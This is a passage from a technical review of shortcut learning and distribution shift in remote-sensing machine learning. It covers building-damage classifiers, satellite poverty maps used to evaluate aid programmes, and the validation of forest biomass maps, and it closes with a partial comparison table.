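Overall macro-F1 rose slightly for all nine models. Combining any three models tends to help, so Guo and colleagues also tried combining three ordinary classifiers. That raised the overall score about as much but made almost no difference for isolated buildings. The improvement on isolated buildings therefore came from the added classifiers' inputs and training.

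Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. Detection of real isolated damage rose for five models, stayed the same for one and fell slightly for three. Every combination still missed at least a third of these buildings. The remedy is much less effective for finding a single collapsed house than the results on moved buildings suggest.

### Why pasted damage was a poor teacher

An earlier remedy was to train models on artificial examples of isolated damage. Melamed, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *xFBD*, took images of Palu, Indonesia, from before the 2018 tsunami and blended a single damaged building from a post-tsunami image into each one. Models trained only on xBD detect almost none of these buildings (1% to 6% in Guo and colleagues' tests).

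Guo and colleagues retrained a classifier with such composites, and it detected 88% of the pasted buildings in the xFBD test set. On real images, it detected 60.7% of isolated damaged buildings, up from 58.4%, but it correctly classified 72.6% of isolated intact buildings, down from 75.4%. The average of these two rates did not improve, and the classifier's overall score fell.

The composites introduce their own shortcut because every pasted building is damaged and everything around it is intact. Any trace of blending therefore predicts damage perfectly, and a classifier can pass the synthetic test by detecting it. The composites also include no intact buildings among damaged ones, so they do not teach a classifier to avoid false alarms there. Guo and colleagues' method of swapping surroundings avoids both problems because it gives both intact and damaged buildings new neighbours of either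 kind, so traces of blending reveal little about the label.

Melamed and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result. Their original network found none of 45 real isolated damaged buildings, but it found some after training on composites. This is compatible with the losses Guo and colleagues saw on intact buildings among damaged ones, because the earlier test included no such group and its 45 buildings came from the same disaster as the composites. A network that had become more likely to report damage would have improved on isolated damaged buildings but not on intact buildings among damaged ones.

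### Disasters outside the training data

Guo and colleagues tested the added classifiers on an unseen event in the town of İslahiye. One existing model, ChangeOS, found 1% of the town's destroyed buildings by itself and 32% with the added classifiers. Two others rose from 32% to 41% and from 31% to 42%. On the outskirts, snow had made the ground brighter in the later image, and one model misclassified 11 of 38 intact buildings as damaged. The added classifiers corrected nine of these errors. The snow changed the buildings' surroundings for a reason unrelated to damage, and a domain node pointing to the image would represent this. These results come from one town and don't establish that the surroundings cause most failures in new disasters.

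Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* that the official xBD test images come from disasters that also appear in the training set. Using free satellite images with 10-metre pixels, they compared models on this split and on one whose test disasters are absent from the training set. ChangeMamba, the best model on familiar disasters, fell from 0.80 to 0.66 on the competition's score, while a simpler model fell from 0.76 to 0.71 and so scored higher on the unseen disasters.

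*Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Shibli, Nascetti and Ban, 2026) reports a larger drop for simple classifiers built on four foundation models, which had to decide whether an image contained any damaged building. On xBD images, balanced accuracy (0.5 for guessing) fell from 0.81 to 0.64 when the test disaster was not in the training data. It fell from 0.82 to 0.57 on BRIGHT, which pairs ordinary images from before a disaster with radar images from after it.

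On BRIGHT, the pre-disaster image alone scored as well as both images together (0.57), and the number of buildings alone scored higher (0.65). The label's definition makes this count informative too, since an image with more buildings has more chances to contain a damaged one. Shibli and colleagues caution that the predictive value of such a cue doesn't prove that the image classifiers used it harmfully.

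The BRIGHT Challenge, a 2026 competition, tested entrants on a Californian wildfire and a Jamaican hurricane that were absent from the training data. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team that led on familiar disasters fell from 0.513 to 0.069 on the competition's precision score when tested on the new ones. Teams' rankings on the familiar and new disasters were only weakly correlated (0.35). The sensors, season and geography also changed between the two tests, so the drop has several possible causes.

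The winning method gives some evidence about the effect of a change in the mix of damage levels. Most affected buildings in the wildfire were destroyed, whereas most in the hurricane were damaged but standing. The winners identified the type of scene, adjusted the threshold for each damage level accordingly, and trained their models further on the models' most confident predictions for the new images. These steps, together with combining several models, raised their score from 0.110 to 0.182. Their approach resembles the correction for a change in prevalence, except that they inferred the new mix from unlabelled images, and it isn't always possible to tell from such images whether prevalence or appearance has changed.

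Microsoft's AI for Good lab avoids direct transport by collecting labels from the target disaster. Its platform, which Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) describe in *HASTE*, trains a new model for each disaster on buildings or areas that an analyst labels during the response. The platform and its predecessors have supported more than thirty disaster responses since 2023. In tests on xBD, models trained with labels for 5% of the buildings in each disaster matched a conventional network trained on all of them.

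Even with local labels, a model whose input extends beyond the building's outline may again learn to predict damage from the surrounding buildings if the labels come only from flattened blocks and untouched ones. Labelling some buildings that differ from their neighbours would make this less likely and let the analyst check for it.

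## Satellite poverty maps and the programmes evaluated with them

Household wealth isn't visible from above, so a model that maps it has to rely on things that accompany it, such as roofs, roads and lights at night. Aid agencies use such maps to decide where to send money, and economists use them to judge whether a programme worked. Accurate prediction isn't enough for judging a programme, because the programme can change roofs or roads without changing what people earn.

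### How the maps work

In most African countries, at least four years pass between national surveys of household wealth or consumption. Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, trained a neural network to fill the gaps. Their labels came from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which had visited more than 500,000 households in 19,669 villages and urban neighbourhoods across 23 African countries. The researchers combined each household's answers about its possessions and housing, including phones, cars, floor quality and electricity, into a wealth index, and averaged the index by village. The network received a daytime image of the 6.7-kilometre square around each village and an image of its lights at night.

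In countries left out of training, the predictions explained 70% of the variation in village wealth on average. A network given only the night lights did almost as well, although bright light does not always indicate wealth. Gas flares in southern Nigeria, for example, are very bright, but the places around them are not correspondingly wealthy, and the combined model learned to ignore the flares.

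The wealth index does not measure income. In three countries with suitable data, it shared about half of its variation with the logarithm of household consumption.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, turned these data into PovertyMap, a test of how well a model works in countries it wasn't trained on. One score is the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth. The other, which *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) also uses, is the lower of the urban and rural correlations. Moving to new countries lowered the first score by only 0.04 but the second by 0.12. A more recent model, in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), had a correlation of 0.868 on new villages in the training countries and 0.830 across ten new countries.

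By this measure, the maps transport fairly well between countries. But correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. Overestimating every village's wealth by the same amount would leave the correlation unchanged, even if it placed thousands of poor villages above the poverty line.

### Telling towns from countryside

Towns are usually richer than the countryside and easy to recognise from above. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) examined how much the maps rely on this difference. In each of ten countries, they trained a model on three quarters of the regions and tested it on the rest. They also simulated aid programmes that used the predictions to select the poorest fifth of regions.

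| Regions compared | Rank correlation with surveyed wealth | Share of the poorest fifth found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.71–0.83 | 54–71% |
| Urban regions only | 0.51–0.74 | 46–65% |
| Rural regions only | 0.40–0.82 | 38–73% |

The ranges are across countries. In every country, the correlation was substantially lower within urban regions, rural regions or both than nationwide.

A map may correlate less well with wealth among towns than nationwide even if its errors there are no larger, because wealth may vary less among towns. For example, if a map's errors are unrelated to wealth and equally large everywhere, and its nationwide correlation is 0.82, the correlation among towns will be 0.65 when the standard deviation of wealth there is 60% of the nationwide figure. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.756 in rural areas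 and 0.516 in urban ones, and mentions the narrow range of urban wealth scores as a possible reason. All 1,925 small districts below its poverty threshold were rural. The paper points out that its wealth measure is unsuitable for finding poor people in cities, so this result doesn't mean that there are none.

The reason for the low correlation matters little to an aid programme that works only in towns, however, because the map will miss many of the poorest towns either way.

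Aiken and colleagues also trained models to predict only whether a region was urban, and compared the output with wealth.

| Country | Rank correlation of predicted wealth with surveyed wealth | Rank correlation of predicted "urban" with surveyed wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Nigeria | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Kenya | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| India | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| United States | 0.71 | 0.24 |

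In Honduras, Peru and Nigeria, a model trained only to tell towns from countryside ranked regions by wealth almost as well as one trained to predict wealth. But we can't subtract one column from the other to find how much of the wealth model's score comes from telling towns from countryside, because the urban model's output is a probability that may also reflect how built-up a place is. In Nigeria, that output tracked wealth better (0.72) than the survey's urban/rural labels did (0.58), so the model probably picked up differences among towns or among villages too. In India and the United States, the wealth model must have relied mostly on something other than how urban a place is.

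The surveyed urban-rural division had a rank correlation with wealth of 0.77 in Peru and 0.28 in the United States. For a model moved between two such countries, the domain node would point to wealth, because living in a town predicts wealth much better in one than in the other. Within a single country, urban status is a legitimate predictor for a national programme, but it can't help a programme that covers only towns, just as a chest drain can't help to rank patients who don't have one.

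National programmes can also misdirect aid. In Peru, rural regions made up 97% of the poorest fifth of regions but only 92% of those selected from the map. Seven other countries had smaller shortfalls of rural regions. In the Philippines, rural regions made up 90% of the poorest fifth but 94% of those selected. The United States also had an excess of rural regions, but a smaller one.

Aiken and colleagues suggest two causes that work in opposite directions. Predictions tend to lie closer to the average than the true values, which makes poor rural regions look richer than they are. But a model that uses buildings and roads as signs of wealth will overestimate the wealth of poor people in cities. To separate these effects, they added random noise to the surveyed wealth until it was as inaccurate as the predictions. The noise reduced the aid allocated to rural regions in the Philippines and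 the United States, so random error can't explain why these regions were allocated too much aid when the satellite map was used.

One remedy is to shift the predictions so that the urban and rural averages match the survey. This sends more aid to rural regions, which helps in most of the countries but can increase the error in the Philippines and the United States. A second remedy, setting separate thresholds for urban and rural regions, brought the shares close to the right ones in all ten countries. It can't improve the choice of which towns to help, because it doesn't change their ranking. Both remedies require reliable records of which regions are urban. When the researchers predicted this from the same satellite images, recalibration brought little or no improvement.

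### When a programme changes the image

A map can also mislead people who use it to evaluate a programme. Suppose that a poverty map relies on metal roofs, because families who can afford them buy them. If a programme then gives metal roofs to poor villages, the map will report that the villages have become wealthier, whatever has happened to their incomes:

programme → roofs → image, and wealth → roofs

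A map that relies on paved roads will show a gain when a programme paves roads, and one that relies on night lights will show a gain from electrification. A further problem is that Yeh and colleagues' index counts electricity and floor quality as wealth, so even a perfect prediction of the index would rise when a programme connected homes to the grid or laid new floors.

A map can predict wealth well without supporting a valid estimate of a programme's effect. In an invented example, half of all villages are wealthy, and most roofs are metal in 90% of wealthy villages and 10% of poor ones. The map gives villages with mostly metal roofs a 90% chance of being wealthy and the others a 10% chance. These probabilities are correct, and a classifier based on them labels 90% of villages correctly.

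Researchers then test two programmes, each in a random half of the villages in a trial. One provides free metal roofs and has no effect on wealth. The other provides cash, which raises the share of wealthy villages from 50% to 70% without changing how often wealthy villages have metal roofs.

| | Free roofs | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Treated villages with metal roofs | 100% | 66% |
| Untreated villages with metal roofs | 50% | 50% |
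| Average predicted chance of being wealthy, treated | 90% | 62.8% |
| Average predicted chance of being wealthy, untreated | 50% | 50% |
| Effect according to the map | +40 points | +12.8 points |
| True effect | 0 | +20 points |
| Accuracy of the map in treated villages | 50% | 90% |

A survey of a few treated villages would reveal the first error, because the map's accuracy there falls to 50%. The second is harder to notice because the map is as accurate in the treated villages as elsewhere, even though it misses more than a third of the effect.

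Prevalence shift causes the second error, and any programme that makes people wealthier will produce it. Cash made wealth more common, so 95% of treated villages with metal roofs are now wealthy, as are 21% of those without, but the map still uses the earlier rates of 90% and 10%.

### Surrogates come before the outcome

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome they care about takes years to appear. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, an earlier change that predicts the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a drug x, a patient's cholesterol level z and heart disease y. (In the formulas from here on, x is a treatment or programme, not an image.)

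A first trial records all three and finds that cholesterol is a good surrogate. Manufacturers then start selling other products that lower cholesterol, so cholesterol now responds differently to the drug. To find the drug's effect on heart disease under the new conditions without running another trial, researchers can use

P*(y∣do(x)) = Σ_z P(y∣do(x), z) P*(z∣x).

The first factor comes from the old trial. The second comes from observing who takes the drug now and what their cholesterol is.

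The formula depends on two assumptions. First, the mechanism that produces heart disease, given the drug and the cholesterol level, must be the same as before. The domain node then points only to cholesterol, and conditioning on cholesterol closes the path from the node to the disease. Second, the drug and cholesterol must have no common cause, so that P*(z∣do(x)) equals P*(z∣x). The formula still holds if the drug affects the heart in ways other than through cholesterol, because the first factor includes x.

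Economists who evaluate a programme with a poverty map often treat the image as a surrogate. They learn P(y∣image) from surveys, apply it to the images of treated and untreated villages, and compare the averages. Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, found this two-step method in half of the relevant papers published in leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024.

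The method would be valid if the programme affected wealth only through what the image records, and if the relation between image and wealth were the same in the trial as in the surveys. But in Pearl and Bareinboim's formula, z contributes to the outcome, as cholesterol does to heart disease. Here wealth affects the image, so the image can't take the place of z. If the trial villages differ from the surveyed ones in how people become wealthy, a domain node points directly to wealth, and conditioning on the image doesn't block that path. If they differ in how wealth affects the image, the node points to the image, which is a collider, so conditioning on it opens a path from the node to wealth.

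### Working backwards from the image

Rambachan and colleagues instead assume that the image is an effect of the outcome. Their main assumption, which they call stability, is that P(image∣wealth, programme) is the same in the trial and the surveys, if necessary after accounting for features such as soil or season. The distribution of wealth and the programme's effect can both differ between the trial and the surveys.

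They add a second assumption for cases in which the surveys don't cover both treated and untreated places. The programme must affect the image only through the outcome:

programme → wealth → image

Programmes that provide free roofs violate this assumption because the roofs change the satellite image directly, not only through wealth. If the surveys include treated and untreated places at each level of wealth, researchers can learn how both kinds of place look in the images and account for this direct effect.

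Let H be any number calculated from the image, such as 1 for metal roofs and 0 for other roofs. When the outcome has two values and both assumptions hold, the effect of the programme is

effect = [mean H if treated − mean H if untreated] / [mean H if wealthy − mean H if poor].

The numerator comes from the trial and the denominator from the surveys. In the cash example, treatment raised the share of villages with metal roofs by 16 points, and that share differs by 80 points between wealthy and poor villages. Dividing 16 by 80 gives 0.2, which is the correct effect of 20 points.

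For the free roofs, the formula gives 50/80, or 62.5 points, which is further off than the map's 40. A correction that assumes no direct effect magnifies the error when a direct effect exists.

Rambachan and colleagues propose a check that could detect this. If their assumptions hold, different choices of H should give the same estimate, apart from chance variation. Free roofs would produce a large effect when H measures roofs and none when it measures night lights. The check wouldn't detect the problem in a programme that changed roofs and lights in the same proportions as real wealth does.

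They also prove that, under their assumptions and for a two-valued outcome, the two-step method always gives κ times the true effect. κ is less than 1 unless the image reveals the outcome perfectly, and in the cash example it is 0.64. If κ differs between groups of villages, the overall estimate can have the wrong sign, for example when the method captures most of a loss in one region but little of a larger gain in another.

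They tested how much this matters with realistic images by running simulations based on forest cover in Uganda. Their image model distinguished forested from unforested areas with an AUC of 0.967, but the two-step method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect as little as 25% of the time. Their own method's intervals contained it about 95% of the time, though the simulated data were designed to satisfy that method's assumptions.

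A real experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh provides a harder test. It introduced payment cards with biometric identification in some places earlier than in others, and the researchers had poverty data for all 291 subdistricts in the study. They estimated the cards' effects using the data from only 136 of these, together with satellite images and data from villages outside the study. The estimates were close to those from the full data for all three measures of poverty. For example, the cards reduced the share of villages in the bottom quarter for consumption by an estimated 5.3 percentage points. But the standard error was 4.4 points, and the other two estimates were about as uncertain, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. For consumption, a test also narrowly rejected the assumption that the cards had no direct effect on the images. The test did not reject this assumption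 for the other two measures.

In Punjab, another experiment paid farmers not to burn their fields after harvest. The two-step method gave a reduction in burning of 7.5 percentage points, while Rambachan and colleagues estimate about 14. Their assumptions are more plausible here than for wealth. Burning chars the soil, which changes the infrared light it reflects, and a payment is unlikely to change that light except by reducing burning. But nobody has complete records of which fields burned, so neither estimate can be checked against the true figure. The larger estimate also has a standard error of 7.8 points.

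### Predictions shrink towards the mean

The same loss occurs when wealth is a continuous score. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) explains it with a village that scores 80 on a 100-point wealth index. If the training data contain one such village and thousands of similar-looking ones that score about 70, the model minimises its expected error by predicting something closer to 70. Predictions for very poor villages are too high for the same reason.

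They describe this shrinkage with a straight line:

predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m + error,

where k is between 0 and 1. If the programme is randomised and the error is unrelated to it, the difference in predicted wealth between treated and untreated villages is on average k times the true effect. For models that they trained on DHS surveys from 30 African countries, k averaged 0.79, although the models explained about 75% of the variation in wealth. A programme that raised wealth by ten points would appear to raise it by 7.9.

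Their simplest remedy is to estimate k and m from surveyed villages left out of training, then subtract m from each prediction and divide by k. The team that makes the map can do this once, without knowing which programmes others will evaluate with it. In the cash example, the average prediction is 82% for wealthy villages and 18% for poor ones, so k is 0.64, and dividing 12.8 points by 0.64 gives 20 points again. For a two-valued outcome, this is Rambachan and colleagues' formula with the map's prediction as H. It therefore fails in the same way for free roofs, because they make the error depend on the programme.

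In simulations, Pettersson and colleagues regressed the estimated effects on the true ones, which should give a slope of 1. The slope was 0.535 without correction and 1.008 with this remedy.

They prefer a second remedy, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, which had a slope of 0.995. It adjusts each prediction according to how densely other predictions cluster around it:

corrected prediction = [prediction + σ² × (slope of the log density at that prediction)] / k,

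where σ² is the variance of the error. The paper estimates the density separately for treated and untreated villages. The added term then averages to zero within each group, so only the division by k can change the difference between them. But Pettersson and colleagues write that they set k to 1 in their experiments. The improvement they report must therefore come from something other than the formula as they state it, such as a density estimated from both groups together. The case for the simpler remedy is clearer.

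They also compared predictions with surveys for real aid projects funded by the World Bank and China. For each type of project, they calculated the difference in wealth between villages in districts with and without such a project, first from surveys and then from predictions. The two results differed by an average of 0.69 points on the 100-point index without correction and 0.57 with the Tweedie method. Donors didn't choose these districts at random, so the difference in wealth may not be an effect of aid, and the comparison tests only whether predictions can reproduce the difference found in surveys. The researchers warn that their methods correct only for shrinkage.

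### Differences between villages and changes within them

Both approaches use differences between rich and poor villages to interpret a change within a village. But a family whose income rises this year may not replace its roof for several years, so a newly wealthy village can look like a poor one from above. In that case, P(image∣wealth) differs between the trial and the surveys, and even the corrected estimate will be too small.

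Yeh and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. Their models explained 70% of the differences in wealth between villages but only 15% to 17% of the changes over time. Models that used only night lights explained less than 1% of the changes, although they predicted differences between villages almost as well as the combined model. Some of this gap comes from the surveys, because the average change was small (0.08 standard deviations of the index) and random error in either of the two surveys could easily hide it.

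The safest remedy is to survey a random sample of the treated and untreated villages in the trial. Prediction-powered inference, a method that combines a small survey with many predictions, uses this sample to estimate the map's average error in each group and subtracts it. For the free roofs, the error is 40 points in treated villages and zero in untreated ones, so the corrected effect is zero. The method requires no assumption about how wealth affects the image.

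But the sample has to come from the trial. Rambachan and colleagues show that using errors from another region can bias the result if baseline wealth or the programme's effect differs there. Pettersson and colleagues object that such surveys cost millions of dollars and that cuts to USAID, the American aid agency that coordinated them, make new ones unlikely. A small survey can give more precise estimates if researchers assume stability. In Rambachan and colleagues' simulations, combining a random sample from the trial with existing surveys from elsewhere gave standard errors up to 40% smaller than prediction-powered inference with the trial sample alone.

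## Forest biomass maps and spatially clustered samples

Forest biomass maps, like poverty maps, depend on ground surveys. Researchers estimate how much carbon a forest holds from its aboveground biomass, the weight of the trees on each hectare. Foresters can calculate this for a small plot by measuring its trees. To map the forest between plots, researchers train a model to predict biomass from satellite images and climate records.

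Two widely used maps of tropical biomass show opposite patterns in central Africa, although their models had good accuracy scores. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, attribute this contradiction to how researchers test such models. They reproduced the usual approach with surveys of 11.8 million trees from 113 logging concessions in five countries. After quality checks, they had biomass estimates for 28,225 one-kilometre pixels. They trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, on nine satellite variables and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil.

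They tested it by cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the rest.

| Division of the pixels | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random parts | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 geographical clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model: always predict the training average | – | 82 |

In a further test, they removed all training pixels within a set distance of each test pixel. R² fell from 0.50 with no buffer to about 0.15 with a 50 km buffer and almost zero beyond 100 km.

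### Recognising places

In these data, forests up to about 120 km apart tend to have similar biomass. Climate also changes gradually across the map. Suppose only one district has an average temperature of 24.1°C and 1,690 mm of rain a year, and its forest holds 310 tonnes of biomass per hectare because nobody has logged it for a century. A flexible model can learn to predict 310 tonnes from that combination of temperature and rain. It will then predict biomass correctly for unsurveyed pixels in the district without having learned how temperature or rain affects trees. Similarly, the damage models that Guo and colleagues tested could be right about a building because of its neighbours.

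Ploton and colleagues found that a model given only each pixel's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every buffer distance. They also predicted a pixel's coordinates from the satellite and environmental variables with a typical error of about 25 km. Neither result proves that the biomass model relied on location.

The collapse beyond 100 km is stronger evidence, because a general relationship between rainfall and biomass should hold at longer distances. Unfamiliar conditions probably don't explain the collapse, since the researchers tested only on pixels whose predictor values fell within the range of the remaining training data. But the model may have learned real relationships that hold only locally, which would also fail at a distance.

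The problem also occurs outside forest mapping. A global map of soil nematodes had an R² of 0.86 under random cross-validation, and Ploton and colleagues got an R² of 0.8 using only coordinates as predictors.

### The same forest or another one

A causal diagram of the suspect association looks like this:

predictors ← location → unrecorded conditions → biomass

The unrecorded conditions might include past logging or fires. Someone who wants a map of the region that contains the plots will use the model where those conditions still apply, so location remains informative. Someone who takes the model to another region has to add a domain node:

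D → unrecorded conditions → biomass

What the model learned about the biomass of particular places then has no reason to hold.

*Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) defines the accuracy of a map of the sampled region as an average over every pixel, including those next to a plot. Spatial cross-validation, which keeps test data away from training data, measures the error only in places far from any plot. The paper recommends a probability sample, in which every pixel has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Some test pixels will be close to training pixels, but only about as often as the map's pixels are, so this doesn't bias the estimate.

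An earlier simulation compared the methods by treating an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth and repeatedly training models on 500 of its pixels. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reran the simulation in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* and added a case in which the model has to predict a new region.

| Training pixels | Random cross-validation | Spatial cross-validation |
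|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly or at random | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic |
| In clusters | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |
| All outside the mapped region | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |

The last row describes a problem with using spatial cross-validation to predict performance in a new region. The held-out blocks still come from the source region, so they can't test the model under conditions that exist only in the target region.

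The central African plots form dense clusters with large gaps between them. Given Wadoux and colleagues' results, an R² of 0.53 is therefore probably too high for the whole region and 0.14 too low. If the error were 56.5 tonnes in half of the forest and 77.5 in the other half, the overall error would be about 68 tonnes. Ploton and colleagues also mapped the expected R² of each pixel from its distance to the nearest surveyed pixel. This map is more useful than either single score.

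Wadoux and colleagues object that Ploton and colleagues tested only the accuracy of a map, not the strength of the relationships between biomass and the predictors. The objection seems unfair, because the comparison with a coordinates-only model indirectly tests those relationships.

Linnenbrink and colleagues propose choosing cross-validation folds so that test pixels are about as far from the training data as the map's pixels are from the plots. This gave reliable estimates in every scenario they simulated except the one with a new region.

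### Where the training data give support

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, ask where anyone should use a model at all. They compare each new place with the training place whose predictor values are most similar, giving more weight to the predictors that matter most to the model:

dissimilarity = distance to the most similar training place / average distance between training places

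These are distances between predictor values, not geographic distances. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the same index for each training place, comparing it only with places in other cross-validation folds, and use the 95th percentile of these values as a threshold. The area of applicability consists of the places whose index is below the threshold, where the cross-validation error should hold on average.

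In one of their simulations, on a scale from 0 to 1, cross-validation estimated a typical error of 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. In another simulation, with clustered training data, random cross-validation estimated an error of 0.021, and leaving out whole clusters gave an estimate of 0.039. The true errors in the corresponding areas of applicability were 0.024 and 0.043, so both estimates were nearly right, but random cross-validation had a much smaller area.

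The method checks whether the training data cover the conditions in the target, and any reweighting also requires that coverage. It can't detect a domain node that points to biomass, because it uses only the predictors. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the quantity they simulated was a clear function of the predictors, so their simulations couldn't include that kind of failure. The model in central Africa failed even where each predictor was within its training range.

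### How the plots entered the sample

The central African plots all come from logging concessions, so the diagram also needs a sample-selection node:

S ← location → unrecorded conditions → biomass

The distribution of biomass given the predictors is recoverable only if the predictors close this path, according to the recovery theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. They would close it if they identified the location exactly, but then every pixel in the gaps would have a combination of predictors that no plot has. Interpolation fills the gaps by assuming that nearby forests are alike, which is not in the diagram and is a useful assumption in these data only up to about 100 km.

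Even if the selection of plots doesn't change the relation between predictors and biomass, a test score can misstate the map's error because it averages over the plots instead of the whole map. Suppose that 90% of plots but only 30% of the forest lie near a road, and that the map's average error is 50 tonnes per hectare near roads and 80 elsewhere. The average error is 53 tonnes per hectare over the plots but 71 over the forest. Holding out whole blocks of plots doesn't correct this, because the overall share of test plots near roads stays the same.

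Whether the plots can give the map's true accuracy depends on what decided their placement.

| What decided the placement | Is the map's accuracy recoverable? |
|---|---|
| A lottery with known chances for every pixel | Yes |
| Only recorded features, such as slope or distance from a road | Yes, by weighting, if every kind of place has some plots |
| Biomass itself, for example if companies sought out forests with large trees | Not without outside data |
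| A rule that excluded some kinds of place entirely | Not for those places |

The best test of weighting comes from farmland. In *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) chose five European regions where farmers' subsidy declarations record the crop on every declared parcel. They simulated six ways survey teams depart from random sampling, such as skipping small parcels or high ground. They then trained a model to distinguish surveyed parcels from a random sample of all parcels, and gave more weight to surveyed parcels of the kinds teams tended to miss.

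For the worst survey practice in each region, random cross-validation overstated macro-F1 by up to 0.19, and holding out 5-km blocks still overstated it by up to 0.18. With weighting, the largest average error was 0.07. The distance-matching method that Linnenbrink and colleagues favour removed at most a quarter of the three largest errors. In two of those regions the simulated teams had favoured large parcels, and matching distances doesn't restore the missing small ones. Collecting labels near roads made almost no difference in these regions.

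Weighting works only if the map is wrong equally often in surveyed and unsurveyed places that have the same recorded features. It also makes estimates less precise. For a Kenyan dataset collected with helmet-mounted cameras along roads, the weighted estimate was 0.61, compared with 0.93 from random cross-validation. Its 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 0.82, because a few heavily weighted labels largely determined the estimate. The 2,478 labels gave about as much precision as 20 equally weighted ones.

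### Shortcut, shift or faulty estimate

Location is a legitimate predictor for a map of the region that contains the plots. No mechanism differs between the plots and the forest around them, so the diagram has no domain node. The problem is the 0.53, which applies only to the surveyed places and their surroundings, not to the whole region. Using location the same way to map another region is shortcut learning, because the path through the unrecorded conditions no longer holds there.

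The same region in a later year can also be a new target. If loggers thin a forest, its climate and terrain stay the same, so a model that predicts from location will keep predicting the old biomass. Such a model is especially unsuitable for monitoring forest loss, even if its original map was accurate.

The plots differ from the target in all of these cases, so they all count as "distribution shift". The term therefore doesn't help a mapmaker decide whether to reweight a test score or survey the new region.

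### Maps built on foundation models

Global maps are now much easier to produce, and *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026) warns of a proliferation of inadequately validated maps. Probability sampling is possible even at this scale. The WorldCereal project used it to check the cropland layer of its global crop map, whereas a recent canopy-height map was checked against its developers' own test set.

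Many mapmakers begin with embeddings from a foundation model such as Google's AlphaEarth, which summarises a year of satellite data for each 10-metre pixel. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted the coordinates of 284 European solar farms from AlphaEarth embeddings with an average error of 180 km. The error was 392 km using a single pixel of ordinary satellite data and about 1,350 km for random guesses. Solar farms look fairly similar everywhere, so the embeddings must contain information about the farms' surroundings or climate. However, four fifths of the farms were in Spain, and the result doesn't show that any particular map relies on location.

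The choice of test can also affect which method developers adopt. *From Pixels to Patches* (2026) compares ways of combining the embeddings of many pixels. On random splits, the methods differed by about one percentage point. On geographically separate splits, simple averaging was 87.3% accurate, compared with 93.0% for a method that also recorded how the pixels varied.

Buffered spatial validation removes training parcels near the test parcels, so a score can fall just because the model has less training data. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) controls for this by removing the same number of training parcels at random in a separate comparison. If accuracy falls further when the nearby parcels are removed, their closeness must have helped.

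Another useful comparison is with a method that ignores the images. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes such a method, which averages nearby biomass estimates from GEDI, an orbiting laser instrument, and gives closer estimates more weight. If a model that uses the images can't predict biomass better than this average, the images have given it no advantage over proximity alone.

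*Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (2026) reports that maps built on AlphaEarth agreed better with GEDI than the European Space Agency's biomass map did in all six areas compared. Typical differences from GEDI were 38 to 104 tonnes per hectare for the AlphaEarth maps and 53 to 176 for the agency's map. But GEDI covers only latitudes up to 51.6° north and south, which leaves out most of the boreal forest, so checking a map there requires ground plots or measurements from another instrument.

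## What the diagrams separate and where they fall short

The seven groups of cases compare as follows. Y is the label, and X is the image together with any other inputs.

| Cases | Source of the misleading link | What differs in the target | Does P(Y∣X) carry over? | Usual label | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, hip fracture | Hospital or department affects both disease and image | Disease rates, scanners or labelling | After reweighting, if only disease rates change | Confounding, domain shift | Reweight by hospital; harmonise images; relabel |
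| COVID-19 X-rays | Compilers chose sources by diagnosis | Patients arrive unselected | Not recoverable from the dataset alone | Confounding, dataset bias | Add the missing combinations of source and diagnosis |
| Chest drains, ink | Treatment or suspicion leaves a trace | Stage of care, marking habits | Yes, between hospitals that treat alike; no, before treatment | Shortcut, hidden stratification | Collect images from before treatment |
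| Race, sex, age | Biology, access to care or labelling | Whichever path ought not to persist | Depends on the path | Bias, shortcut | Correct disease rates by group; relabel; collect better data |
| Building damage | Neighbours share the hazard | How tightly damage clusters; grading rule | Not if clustering or grading changes | Shortcut, domain shift | Label local buildings, including isolated damage |
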